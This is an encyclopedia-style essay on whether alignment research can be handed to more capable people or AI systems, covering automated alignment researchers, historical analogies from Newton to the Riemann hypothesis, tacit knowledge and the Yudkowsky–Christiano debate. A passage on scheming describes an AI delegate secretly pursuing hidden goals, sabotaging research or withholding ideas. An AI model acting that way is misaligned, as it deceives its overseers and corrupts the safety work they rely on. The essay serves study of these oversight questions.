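# Delegating alignment research to more capable people and AI systems

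## What it means to hand over a hard problem

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that their makers intend. Much of the worry concerns superintelligence, an AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody yet knows how to align such a system. Some researchers therefore propose handing the problem to a delegate better able to solve it, whether that is an exceptional mathematician, a person of enhanced intelligence, or an AI system. Others reply that the hardest parts stay with the principal, the person or group that hands over the problem and must live with the result.

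The problem was first called Friendly AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined the term as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. He expected that such systems might quickly improve far past the human level, so he ruled out any solution that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs. Such a solution might work well for a while and then fail completely. From about 2014, researchers began calling the problem alignment instead. Arbital's *AI alignment*, an entry in an online reference work, compares the task to aiming a rocket, which has to be done in addition to building it.

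"Friendly AI" and "aligned AI" mean slightly different things. A Friendly AI is good for humanity. Under the common definition given in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026), an aligned AI does what its user wants, which could include helping a scammer with a phishing attack.

Existing alignment methods rely on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that earn high ratings. OpenAI argued in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that this method will not scale to superintelligence, because people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

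### Why people want to hand it on

Few people work on the problem. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety had the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at the AI company Anthropic have far more promising directions than people to pursue them, and that every hour a researcher spends on a well-specified problem leaves less time for vaguer ones, which need human judgement most.

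Time may be short as well. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI systems speed up the building of still more capable ones. In the other, safe access to capable systems speeds up the work of making their successors safe. If fast AI labour drives the first loop while the second depends on slow and scarce human labour, the humans will probably run out of time unless developers hold back. The first loop has already begun. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say that their models contribute to their own development. In a securities filing quoted in the newsletter *AI #193* in November 2026, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

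Another argument for delegating is that a better mind would find the problem easier. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that alignment looks to them far out of reach for the people now working on it, but not unsolvable.

These reasons favour different delegates. If the field only lacks labour, a delegate no cleverer than today's researchers would be enough, as long as it is fast and cheap to copy. If today's researchers are not able enough, adding more people of the same ability may not help, but a more capable delegate could take a long time to produce. Yudkowsky and Soares want to enhance human intelligence, but they say enhanced researchers could not win a race against AI companies. The researchers would need years or decades, so the plan starts with shutting down frontier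 AI development.

### Three candidates

One way to delegate alignment research without any new technology is to recruit outstanding researchers from other fields. One proposal is to offer Fields Medal winners and champion programmers about $5 million for a year's work on AI safety. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has said that the world's greatest minds should turn to the problem as advanced AI gets close.

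Yudkowsky and Soares think the most promising candidates are people of enhanced intelligence. They imagine using biotechnology to produce people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification) supports the idea with a reversal test. Making people less intelligent would not lower the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity, and it would be odd if the present level happened to be the best one, so raising it would probably lower the risk. The test concerns the intelligence of humanity at large and leaves open whether a small group of enhanced researchers would solve alignment. One advantage of enhanced people, Carlsmith points out, is that they might have human-like values by default. He includes emulations of human brains on computers in this group.

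AI companies are now trying to hand the problem to an AI system, usually called an automated alignment researcher. This is an AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets alignment experiments with little human direction. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's effort and now leads alignment science at Anthropic, does not think the field is ready to align AI smarter than people. According to Transformer, he instead sets the field the "much easier" task of building a model that matches people at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. Much of the dispute is about whether this task really is much easier.

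### The five steps of a delegation

Whoever the delegate is, handing over a problem takes five steps. A patient who needs an operation goes through all of them.

| Step | A patient and a surgeon | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the problem | The patient describes the pain and says what the operation should make possible | The principal says what the AI system should do and what would count as success |
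| Choosing the delegate | The patient picks a surgeon | The principal picks a researcher or an AI model and decides how far to trust it |
| Doing the work | The surgeon operates | The delegate develops ideas, runs experiments and writes proofs |
| Checking the work | The patient and other doctors see whether the pain has gone | The principal judges whether the result is right before relying on it |
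| Taking the answer back | The patient follows the aftercare and lives with the outcome | The principal builds and runs a system on the strength of the answer |

If a patient cannot tell a good surgeon from a bad one, the choosing step fails unnoticed, because the patient still ends up with a surgeon. Most people do want a skilled surgeon. In the survey *Relative Importance of Race, Sex, and Non-demographic Characteristics in Orthopaedic Surgeon Selection*, 82% of US adults rated surgical skill "most important". But skill is hard to see from outside, and people go by what they can see. *Assessing Patient Satisfaction Following Otoplasty* covers online reviews of cosmetic ear surgery. Among the reviewers who explained their choice of surgeon, 34.4% mentioned a good first consultation and 1.6% mentioned technique. The gap between 82% and 1.6% is wide, but these are different groups of people,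 so the figures do not show anyone abandoning their own standard. The ovarian cancer patients in *Patient and Provider Perspectives on Barriers to Accessing Gynecologic Oncologists* did not ask about their surgeon's experience or qualifications, because they trusted the doctor who had referred them and felt that it was not their place to ask.

The natural remedy is to delegate the choice too. *What factors do patients consider when choosing a hand surgeon?* (Debkowska, Lynch and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 303 patients, most of whom had found their surgeon through a referral from a doctor, relatives or friends. But a referring doctor then has to decide which surgeon to recommend, often without much better information than the patient has. The US primary care doctors in *Factors Associated With Primary Care Physician Decision-making* cared a good deal about surgeons' quality but, lacking data,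 judged it from anecdotal contact, and reputation correlates poorly with measured quality. Delegating the choice therefore passes the difficulty to someone who may or may not be better placed to deal with it.

Being unable to judge the work directly is a smaller problem in surgery than in alignment. Somebody could measure how a surgeon's earlier operations turned out, and a patient whose hip stops hurting has learned something about the work without understanding it. Nobody has a record of aligning superintelligence, and Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that one cannot put a powerful AI where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers have to measure something else and argue that it is a good guide to how the AI would behave there.

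The steps that stay with the principal also limit how much time delegation can save. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* works this out with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If the delegate takes over a fraction *p* of the work and does it instantly, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *p*).

Handing over 90% of the work gives a tenfold speed-up, and handing over 99% gives a hundredfold one. Leike has spoken of automated researchers that do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week". Even one thousand years of work in a week is a 52,000-fold speed-up, which would leave the principal with about 0.002% of the work. In a more modest case, the AI writes papers that would each take a person 100 hours, and people spend one hour checking each paper. Research would then go about 100 times faster, with roughly two years' worth done every week, but this assumes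 that an hour is enough to tell whether a paper is sound.

### Three ways for a problem to be hard

A problem may be hard because the answer is hard to find, the question is hard to formulate, or a right answer is hard to recognise. Greater ability clearly helps with finding the answer. Einstein arrived at general relativity from little evidence, long before satellite clocks could have shown that the theory was needed, and Yudkowsky and Soares use him as an example of what a better mind can do.

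It is less clear whether ability helps with formulating the question. In Yudkowsky's 2001 text, a sceptic imagines an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it. The request is mathematically exact but omits everything the person took for granted. Yudkowsky drew the hopeful moral that the case alarms us only because we already judge such an act unfriendly, and that an AI that fully understood this judgement might not need us to spell it out. He also described, as an ideal, an AI that would act rightly even if all its programmers had defined the right action wrongly. On this view, a good enough delegate would correct a badly stated problem. The objection is that an AI can understand what people would want without acting on it, and getting it to act on that understanding is the problem the principal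 hoped to hand over.

The history of science gives reason to doubt that researchers can recognise a right answer. Bowkis and colleagues note that 19th-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of alchemists, who kept thinking they were close to making gold. They expect that enhanced researchers could learn to catch their own rationalisations so well that they would no longer believe clever ideas that do not work.

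If they are right, ability helps only the person who has it to recognise a right answer. A principal who cannot recognise a right answer must still decide whether to believe a delegate who claims to have one. A more capable delegate may even make this decision harder, since Bowkis and colleagues expect more capable AI agents to produce more complex work, which people will find harder to evaluate.

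### Kinds of research, kinds of task

How much these difficulties matter depends on the kind of alignment research. Empirical alignment research uses experiments to pursue a given target, while conceptual alignment research works out what the target should be, how to measure it and what the results imply. Carlsmith distinguishes the two by how people can check the work. Empirical research resembles ordinary science, where experiments can show that an idea is wrong and people have a good record of evaluating the work. People can't check conceptual research mainly by experiment or formal proof, so they have to rely on thinking it through. His standard examples of such fields are philosophy and futurism, where people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

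A related distinction is between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success, so experts reliably agree on whether it has been done. The quality of work on a fuzzy task is a matter of judgement. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about those where human judgement is also systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of related experiments implies about the safety of a new model. Empirical work involves many fuzzy tasks. For example, someone who tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript.

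All of this applies to an honest delegate. An AI system might also be scheming, meaning that it strategically pursues a goal it hides from its overseers. A model that merely cheats on a test to get a better score is not scheming. A scheming delegate could sabotage its research or hold back good ideas, so a principal who suspects scheming needs much stricter checks. But ruling out scheming would not make delegation safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents with no hidden goal could still produce convincing safety assessments that are badly wrong.

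### From Friendly AI to working systems

The history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* dates formal work on the existential safety of AI to the 2000s, when researchers started using decision theory to reason about AI systems. Yudkowsky's 2001 text, from the start of that period, proposed as an ideal an AI that corrects its programmers' philosophy, an early form of the hope that AI might complete the work itself. In July 2023, OpenAI acted on that hope by setting up a team to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", and gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems. The team later disbanded.

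Working systems followed in 2026. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton) presented an agent that reduces safety failures in language models with little human help. In April, Wen and colleagues reported that a team of AI agents had outperformed human researchers on one open alignment problem. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour. In all three cases, the agents worked on problems where they could use a score to measure their progress.

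## Past and present researchers: is a hard problem hard for everyone?

Handing a problem to a better researcher helps only if the problem is easier for that researcher. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that colleagues at MIT and Princeton brought him integrals they could not do, and that he could often do them by differentiating under the integral sign, a method he had learned from a book. His colleagues had already tried the standard methods, so the integrals they brought him needed a different one, and he could solve them without being cleverer than they were. Some problems, however, are impossible for everyone. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no method using only compass and straightedge can trisect every angle, so even a better geometer could not have found one.

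Nobody knows where alignment lies between these cases. The failures so far are a poor guide, because everyone who has tried an open problem has failed, and a near miss looks the same from outside as a distant one. If the best researchers have only just fallen short, someone slightly better might succeed and go on to solve several other open problems, but if they have fallen far short, someone slightly better will fail too.

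### Yudkowsky's comparisons

Yudkowsky compared researchers of different eras and abilities in several essays. *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008) describes a volunteer who was eager to work on Friendly AI but who, in Yudkowsky's opinion, had no hope of succeeding. The volunteer replied that if someone with a master's degree in chemistry wasn't intelligent enough, Yudkowsky would have trouble finding help. Yudkowsky thought that people find it hard to tell apart the levels of ability above their own, and that there are levels above even the best person in the world that nobody happens to occupy. The best physicist in ancient Greece, for example, might not have been able to imagine Newton.

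If a problem that is hard for some researchers can be easy for more capable ones, then the failure of today's best researchers to solve alignment does not show that nobody could. But comparing Newton with the Greek physicists does not separate ability from available knowledge. Newton may have been more capable than any of them, but he also had algebra, Galileo's work on falling bodies and Kepler's laws. The example therefore doesn't show how far he would have got if he had been born in ancient Athens.

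In the same essay, Yudkowsky remarked, not seriously, that Newton "only had to invent first-year undergraduate stuff". He had argued that a creationist cannot understand minds well enough to build one, and he expected someone to object that Newton was a Christian. He replied that judging Newton's religion by what people know today makes about as little sense as judging the difficulty of his physics that way.

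*Einstein's Superpowers* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes another mistake, confusing Einstein's status with his potential as a researcher. Because his achievements made him famous, people suppose that he always had a gift as rare as his reputation. Yudkowsky thinks that minds of this quality are rare but not all that rare, and that most of them never do anything comparable because they choose an unimportant problem, attack it from the wrong angle or do not stay with it for years.

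One reader pointed out that choosing the right problem and persisting with it may be part of what made Einstein exceptional, but he did not always choose well. Another reader noted that he spent his last decades trying to unify gravity and electromagnetism in a classical theory, which most leading physicists correctly saw as a dead end. He was also older by then, so the choice of problem may not fully explain his failure. Still, the example suggests that a principal could recruit someone as capable as Einstein, set him the wrong problem and get nothing useful.

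The comparison closest to delegation is with John Conway, a mathematician known for his work in many fields. In *The Level Above Mine* (Yudkowsky, 2008), Yudkowsky asks an acquaintance, Marcello Herreshoff, whether he has met anyone who seemed substantially more intelligent than Yudkowsky. Herreshoff names Conway, whom he had met at a summer mathematics camp. Yudkowsky sees three ways to take this:

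- The comparison was incomplete. Herreshoff had seen Conway at work on subjects he had mastered, and had not seen Yudkowsky on a subject he knew equally well.
- Conway's mind was specialised in a different direction. Yudkowsky could never match him at mathematics, but Conway would not do so well at AI research.
- Conway was better in every respect. A young Conway who was told the basics might then overtake Yudkowsky and solve problems that had weighed on him for years.

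Conway would have made a poor delegate if his gift was specific to mathematics. But if he was better at everything, Yudkowsky should have been looking for a young Conway, and Yudkowsky did say he wrote partly in the hope that someone younger would read him and surpass him. A single remark from an acquaintance isn't enough to tell which was true. A mathematician who had worked on a project with Conway joined the discussion at Overcoming Bias and found Yudkowsky's ideas more prescient than Conway's, but added that other mathematicians were far above Conway's level.

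Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, doubted that ability can be ranked on a single scale. Replying to *Above-Average AI Scientists*, he suggested that Yudkowsky might rate people highly for being good at the kind of thinking he valued, and overlook talents he was badly placed to judge, some of which might matter more for AI. Yudkowsky answered that he was only making gross distinctions, and that he would not abandon his judgement unless someone offered a better standard. People can delegate a particular problem without settling this argument in general, but they still have to decide which abilities the problem needs. That is hard to do in advance for a problem as loosely defined as alignment.

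### What Newton had to invent

The joke about Newton is worth working through, because it is true in one sense. A first-year student can now test his theory of gravity on the Moon in a few lines. The Moon is about 384,000 km away and goes round the Earth in 27.3 days. Anything that moves steadily round a circle of radius *r* in a time *T* accelerates towards the centre at a rate of

*a* = 4π²*r* / *T*².

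The Moon accelerates toward the Earth at about 0.0027 metres per second squared. A falling apple accelerates at 9.8, roughly 3,600 times as much. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the Earth as the apple is, and 60² is 3,600. The figures fit a force that weakens with the square of the distance.

A textbook gives the student nearly everything needed for this calculation: the formula for circular motion, the principle that it takes a force to change a body's motion but not to keep it moving, the idea that whatever pulls the apple down also holds the Moon in orbit, and the law to try. Newton had to find much of this himself, although he had help from his predecessors, and contemporaries such as Robert Hooke had also suggested an inverse-square law. He then had to show that a sphere attracts as though all its matter were at its centre, to justify measuring the apple's distance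 from the centre of the Earth. He also had to develop much of the mathematics he needed, including calculus, which Gottfried Leibniz invented independently.

The student also avoids the wrong turns, because teachers pass on the route that worked and leave out most of the failures. Suppose a discovery takes 20 steps, each with two plausible options, and the researcher learns only at the end whether the choices were right. There are 2²⁰ possible routes, or a little over a million. A student who is told the right option at each step has only one to follow. Real research gives some feedback along the way, so the true gap is smaller.

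Newton's problems are easy for today's students because he and others solved them, not because the students are more capable than he was. A reader of *Einstein's Superpowers* made the same point about calculus, which is far easier to learn from a teacher than to invent. The history of science therefore gives only limited support to delegation. Much of the difference between ancient and modern physicists comes from the knowledge they inherited, and a brilliant newcomer to alignment would inherit only what the field has worked out so far.

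### Discoveries that several people made

People have often made the same discovery independently, which would seldom happen if great discoveries depended on unique minds. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person made at about the same time. According to *Progression of the Inevitable*, Ogburn and Thomas searched biographies, letters and notebooks for cases from 1420 to 1901, and found five claimants to the steamboat. Two people independently predicted Neptune's existence in 1846. (Roughly) Daily (2025) recounts that Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office only a few hours before his rival Elisha Gray in 1876.

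Drawing on such cases, the sociologist Robert Merton (1963) argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention. Two years earlier he had made the stronger claim that all discoveries are in principle multiple. On that view, the discoveries that need explaining are those made only once. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives his example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose results remained unknown after his death until other scientists rediscovered them.

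Ogburn and Thomas's list of 148 cases does not show how common independent discovery is, because they went looking for such cases and did not count the discoveries that only one person made. People can also disagree about whether two steamboats are the same invention. More recent methods are more systematic. One, described in INSEAD Knowledge, looks for "paper twins", very similar articles that later authors cite side by side so that both teams share the credit. It picks up three discoveries that later won Nobel Prizes. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* describes another, which looks for papers on evolutionary medicine that introduce the same technical word at about the same time.

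Even if Merton was right, the evidence shows only that someone else would have made the discovery, not that anyone could have. Einstein narrowly beat David Hilbert to general relativity, and Henri Poincaré had many of the ideas of special relativity, but neither Hilbert nor Poincaré was an ordinary researcher. Yudkowsky, replying to readers at Overcoming Bias, argued that if a virus killed enough highly intelligent people to lower the whole distribution of intelligence by one standard deviation, the next generation would still have physicists. People who would otherwise have managed a McDonald's would seem bright from an early age, and universities would train them. That seems plausible, but it doesn't establish whether the new physicists would find general relativity, or how much later.

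For alignment, Merton's conditions matter more than his claim of inevitability. If the field lacks the necessary ideas and tools, a single brilliant delegate may be as stuck as the Greek physicist was. It may then be quicker to develop those ideas and tools and bring in more people. If the field already has them, several good teams could solve the problem at about the same time, and a better delegate would mainly get it solved sooner. That could still be very valuable if time is short.

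### Why later discoveries take more effort

Each newcomer to a field has to learn existing knowledge before adding to it. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), he found that the average age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors made their major contributions rose by about six years over the 20th century.

Besides more study, later researchers can need more effort to make the same progress. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors compared research effort with the resulting progress. Engineers have kept doubling the number of components on a computer chip at a roughly steady pace, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The work had become harder because earlier researchers had already used the easier ideas, and there is no reason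 to think that chip designers had become less able.

These figures are evidence against assuming that a problem will be solved because earlier ones were. It is less clear how well they apply to alignment. Chip design was an established industry for most of the period, while alignment is a young field with few workers, so there may still be easy ideas that nobody has tried. The burden of knowledge might also be smaller for an AI system, which does not need years of study for each new specialism. Such a system could combine fields that no single person has time to master.

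### Einstein had a paradigm

Another reader of *Einstein's Superpowers* thought the comparison with Einstein failed for a different reason: Einstein had an established paradigm in physics, while AI had none. AI researchers did not agree on which problems were important, so anyone who wanted to solve AI would have to start by defining the problem.

Physics gave Einstein results to explain, such as the photoelectric effect, and Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism to build on. It also gave him ways to check his theories. General relativity had to agree with Newton's theory where gravity is weak, and it explained a drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds per century that Newton's theory could not. But Einstein had to work out part of the question himself. He had to drop the assumption that all observers share the same time, which most physicists took for granted, to reach special relativity.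 So a strong researcher can help state the problem, at least in a field with ways to correct a bad statement of it.

Early AI research had little of this. Yudkowsky mentions John McCarthy, a founder of the field, who took on human-level AI before anyone knew how hard it was and eventually realised, with regret, that he could not do it. No lone genius succeeded after him either. AI advanced through improvements that many people made and shared. One of Yudkowsky's readers had expected roughly this, pointing to small, continuous gains in services such as Google search. Yudkowsky himself had written that a "mob" of unremarkable researchers might produce an AI by keeping its lucky successes, but with about as much precise control over the result as natural selection had over human beings.

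AI developers now have a working paradigm for making models more capable. Alignment researchers have something like a paradigm for work whose results they can score, as in the 2026 experiments with automated researchers. For conceptual work, they still disagree about which problems matter and what would count as solving them, so the reader's objection still holds there. A more capable delegate might supply the missing paradigm, as Einstein partly did for physics, but the principal would have no equivalent of Mercury's orbit, which physicists used to check Einstein's theory.

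### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI model solved a problem that had resisted able people for 167 years. It concerns the zeta function. For any complex number *s* whose real part is greater than 1, the function is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians extend it to every other complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given limit.

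The Riemann hypothesis was still open in February, when Connes (2026) surveyed 165 years of approaches to it in *The Riemann Hypothesis*. In August, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. Claude did improve a related result, raising the proven minimum share of zeros that lie on Riemann's line to 67.2%. According to Scientific American, it tried 650 ideas that did not work along the way. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said in the magazine that he saw no pathway from these approaches to the hypothesis itself.

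On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a full proof he had found with Claude. The work took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge steered the search and Claude developed the mathematical arguments, taking on more of the work as they went. By the end, Alpöge wrote, Claude had "far outpaced" him.

The Riemann hypothesis was the same in November as in August, so its difficulty had to depend on who attempted it. It is harder to tell which change in the solver made the difference. Alpöge chose the direction and used an internal version of Claude. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. The field had also advanced. On 6 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved a weaker statement, the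 quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, another Oxford mathematician, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the October proof combined many ideas that people had already toyed with. His first impression was that the November proof took a completely different approach.

Experts had not expected this. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might arrive in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven famous problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, by the end of the year. Long experience with a problem evidently did not enable people to predict how hard it would be for a new kind of solver. Researchers who think alignment is far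 out of reach could be wrong in the same way, though the Riemann case does not show that they are.

The proof also illustrates Newton's lesson about finding and learning, because a short proof was far easier to find once a complete one existed. Alpöge's version ran to about 17 million lines of code, much of which he had acknowledged was unnecessary. Five days later, colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports.

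Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, friends of Alessandro Masullo responded by releasing his 940-page draft of a rival proof, which he had worked on without AI for almost 12 years. This is not yet one of Merton's multiples. Readers soon used AI models to find problems in the draft, and Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* notes that page 522 still had a reminder to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros. The Navier–Stokes problem, also on the Clay list, is a better modern example. OpenAI solved it in September while Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster were working on a rival proof, who published a stronger result in November.

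Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". But Understanding AI points out that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. For delegation, two features of the problem matter at least as much as the solver's ability.

One is that other people had already stated the problem exactly, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had to decide what a solution would be. Riemann stated it in ordinary mathematical language in 1859. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described a version in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

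The other is that nobody had to trust the solver. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks each step against basic logical axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, which makes it unlikely that they all share the same bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof within a day, even though no person fully understood it yet.

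Maynard warned that a valid Lean proof can still prove something other than what its readers intended. Two independent tools therefore compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's existing statement of the Riemann hypothesis and found that they matched, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alignment researchers have no such agreed statement to compare a result against.

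## Whether the insight needed for alignment can be taught

Yudkowsky doubts that alignment can be learned the way a student learns from a textbook in an afternoon what took Newton years to find. He thinks reading does not give anyone the ability that the most important research needs. If it did, the people who understand alignment best could write down what they know, and a more capable delegate could start from there.

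*AGI Ruin*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky published in June 2022, is a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He wrote that reading the list cannot turn someone into a core alignment researcher. To be his peer, a person must be able to "spontaneously write it from scratch" without prompting from anyone else. He was sure that some of his analysis was mistaken, and he argued that finding and fixing the mistakes takes the same ability as writing the list. On this view, a reader who agrees with every point but could not have thought of them will not notice when one is wrong or missing.

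His evidence was that nobody else had written such a list, even though he had been busy with other things for about five years. He had also tried very hard, and failed, to replace himself before his health got worse. He allowed that other people might have the knowledge but be unable to write it clearly, though he was not hopeful about this.

Yudkowsky said he had worked all this out from "the null string", meaning without anyone else's arguments to prompt him. In the discussion below the list, he granted that earlier writers such as Hans Moravec and Vernor Vinge had in effect told him that the subject was important.

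### What kind of thing the insight might be

Yudkowsky called the ability an "opaque piece of cognitive machinery" and said he did not know how to train it into others. That description fits at least three different things:

- **Tacit knowledge.** Yudkowsky knows something about the problem that he cannot fully put into words, so his readers get only part of it.
- **A habit of noticing flaws.** He suggested that the ability is related to "security mindset", the habit among computer security specialists of asking how a system could fail instead of how it is meant to work. People usually acquire habits by practice, and a list of facts is a poor substitute.
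- **Rare talent.** He wrote that humanity had only one "gamepiece" that could produce the list. If so, teaching only reveals who already has the talent.

If the insight is tacit knowledge, the principal should have the delegate work beside someone who has it. If it is a habit, the delegate needs exercises with feedback. If it is a talent, the best plan is to show the problem to as many able people as possible and see who makes progress.

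In his passage on paying eminent researchers, Yudkowsky conceded that very talented people, especially those in their twenties who are interested and "have done their reading", are more likely than a random person to make core contributions. So his claim is best taken to mean that reading helps but is not enough.

### The laser that nobody could build from a paper

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher and who observed that people know more than they can tell. One of his examples is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who moves at speed *v* and leans at an angle *θ* stays up by following a curve of radius

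*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan *θ*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Hardly any cyclist knows this formula, and learning it would not stop a beginner from falling off.

The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar in physics when he studied reputable laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser (Collins 1974, *The TEA Set*). None of them got a laser working from written sources alone. Every scientist who succeeded had learned something crucial by talking to other people, and none succeeded by relying on a middleman who had never built a working laser.

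Written accounts failed partly because their authors did not know which details mattered. For example, the wire from the capacitor to one of the electrodes had to be short. Some builders got this right by copying the layout of a working machine, without realising that the length was important, so they could not have warned anyone else.

Collins (2001) defined tacit knowledge as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but that "cannot be, or have not been," set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions. The definition therefore includes knowledge that could be put into words but hasn't been yet. For example, once somebody noticed that the wire had to be short, anyone could write that down. Similarly, the fact that Yudkowsky does not know how to train others in his ability does not show that nobody will ever learn how.

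By this definition, tacit knowledge is also teachable. Collins notes that laboratories can sometimes pass it on by exchanging people. If Yudkowsky's insight is tacit, his readers may have failed to acquire it because they only read his work, and they might acquire it by working with him for a few months.

The comparison should be treated with care, though, because the laboratories were copying a device that already worked, whereas alignment researchers need to find something new. By the standard of the laser study, everyone in alignment is a middleman, because nobody has built an aligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky may have tacit knowledge of why proposals fail, but he does not claim to know how to make one succeed.

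It is also harder to tell whether a student of alignment has learned anything. Course notes on Collins's work, *Tacit knowledge and experimental reproduction*, give his view that the only way to find out whether knowledge has reached another laboratory is to see whether that laboratory's experiment works. Someone learning to build a laser can check whether it fires, but a student of alignment can only produce arguments, which a teacher then has to judge.

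Collins later came to think that much tacit knowledge belongs to a community more than to any one person. According to Taber's (2013) review of his book on the subject, Collins includes the craft knowledge of laboratories in this. If the insight needed for alignment is also communal, hiring or questioning a single gifted person will not transfer it.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), replied to Yudkowsky the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that relatively few researchers work effectively on the most important technical problems, but he did not think Yudkowsky's list showed who could do such work.

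Christiano thought other people had not written such a list because writing one was mostly rhetoric or teaching, which they had no reason to prioritize. He saw this list's main contribution as collecting points that people had already made, so he considered it better evidence about Yudkowsky as a writer than about anyone's ability to do research. He also thought the choice of important ideas reflected Yudkowsky's own interests.

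He then offered as a counterexample ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer themselves. By Christiano's count, the report describes at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity as the roughly 20 technical ones in Yudkowsky's list, and about half of the ten are not in that list. One of the ten is that an AI trained to predict people's judgements will eventually learn their errors too.

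If the count is right, another group had already done much of what Yudkowsky said nobody else could do. The count is weaker evidence that the group did it from scratch, because Christiano had previously discussed these questions with Yudkowsky.

A researcher who had debated Yudkowsky argued that someone who understood these ideas well enough to justify Yudkowsky's confidence would not find them so hard to explain. I would not apply that argument to cyclists, who ride reliably without being able to explain how, but people trust a cyclist's skill because they can see the bicycle stay up.

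Christiano asked for evidence of that sort. He argued that if 20 years of experience had given Yudkowsky better intuitions, Yudkowsky should be able to make better predictions than people without them, and he offered to make competing predictions. He compared their disagreement to one between two mathematicians with different hunches about a theorem, who would settle it with a proof.

Another reader objected that no other field works like this. Nobody expects climate researchers to have discovered climate change for themselves before they can help with it. But climate researchers can use measurements to find out when they are wrong. The objection is strongest for the parts of alignment where researchers can use experiments in the same way, and weaker for conceptual work, where they depend more on noticing their own mistakes.

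### Could anyone show that the claim is false?

Nobody can now take Yudkowsky's test as he stated it. Anyone who writes a similar list today has probably read his, or read someone who has, and asking someone to write one already prompts them. The revised version of *AGI Ruin* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, leaves out the test but keeps his complaint that the field has no way to recognise real progress.

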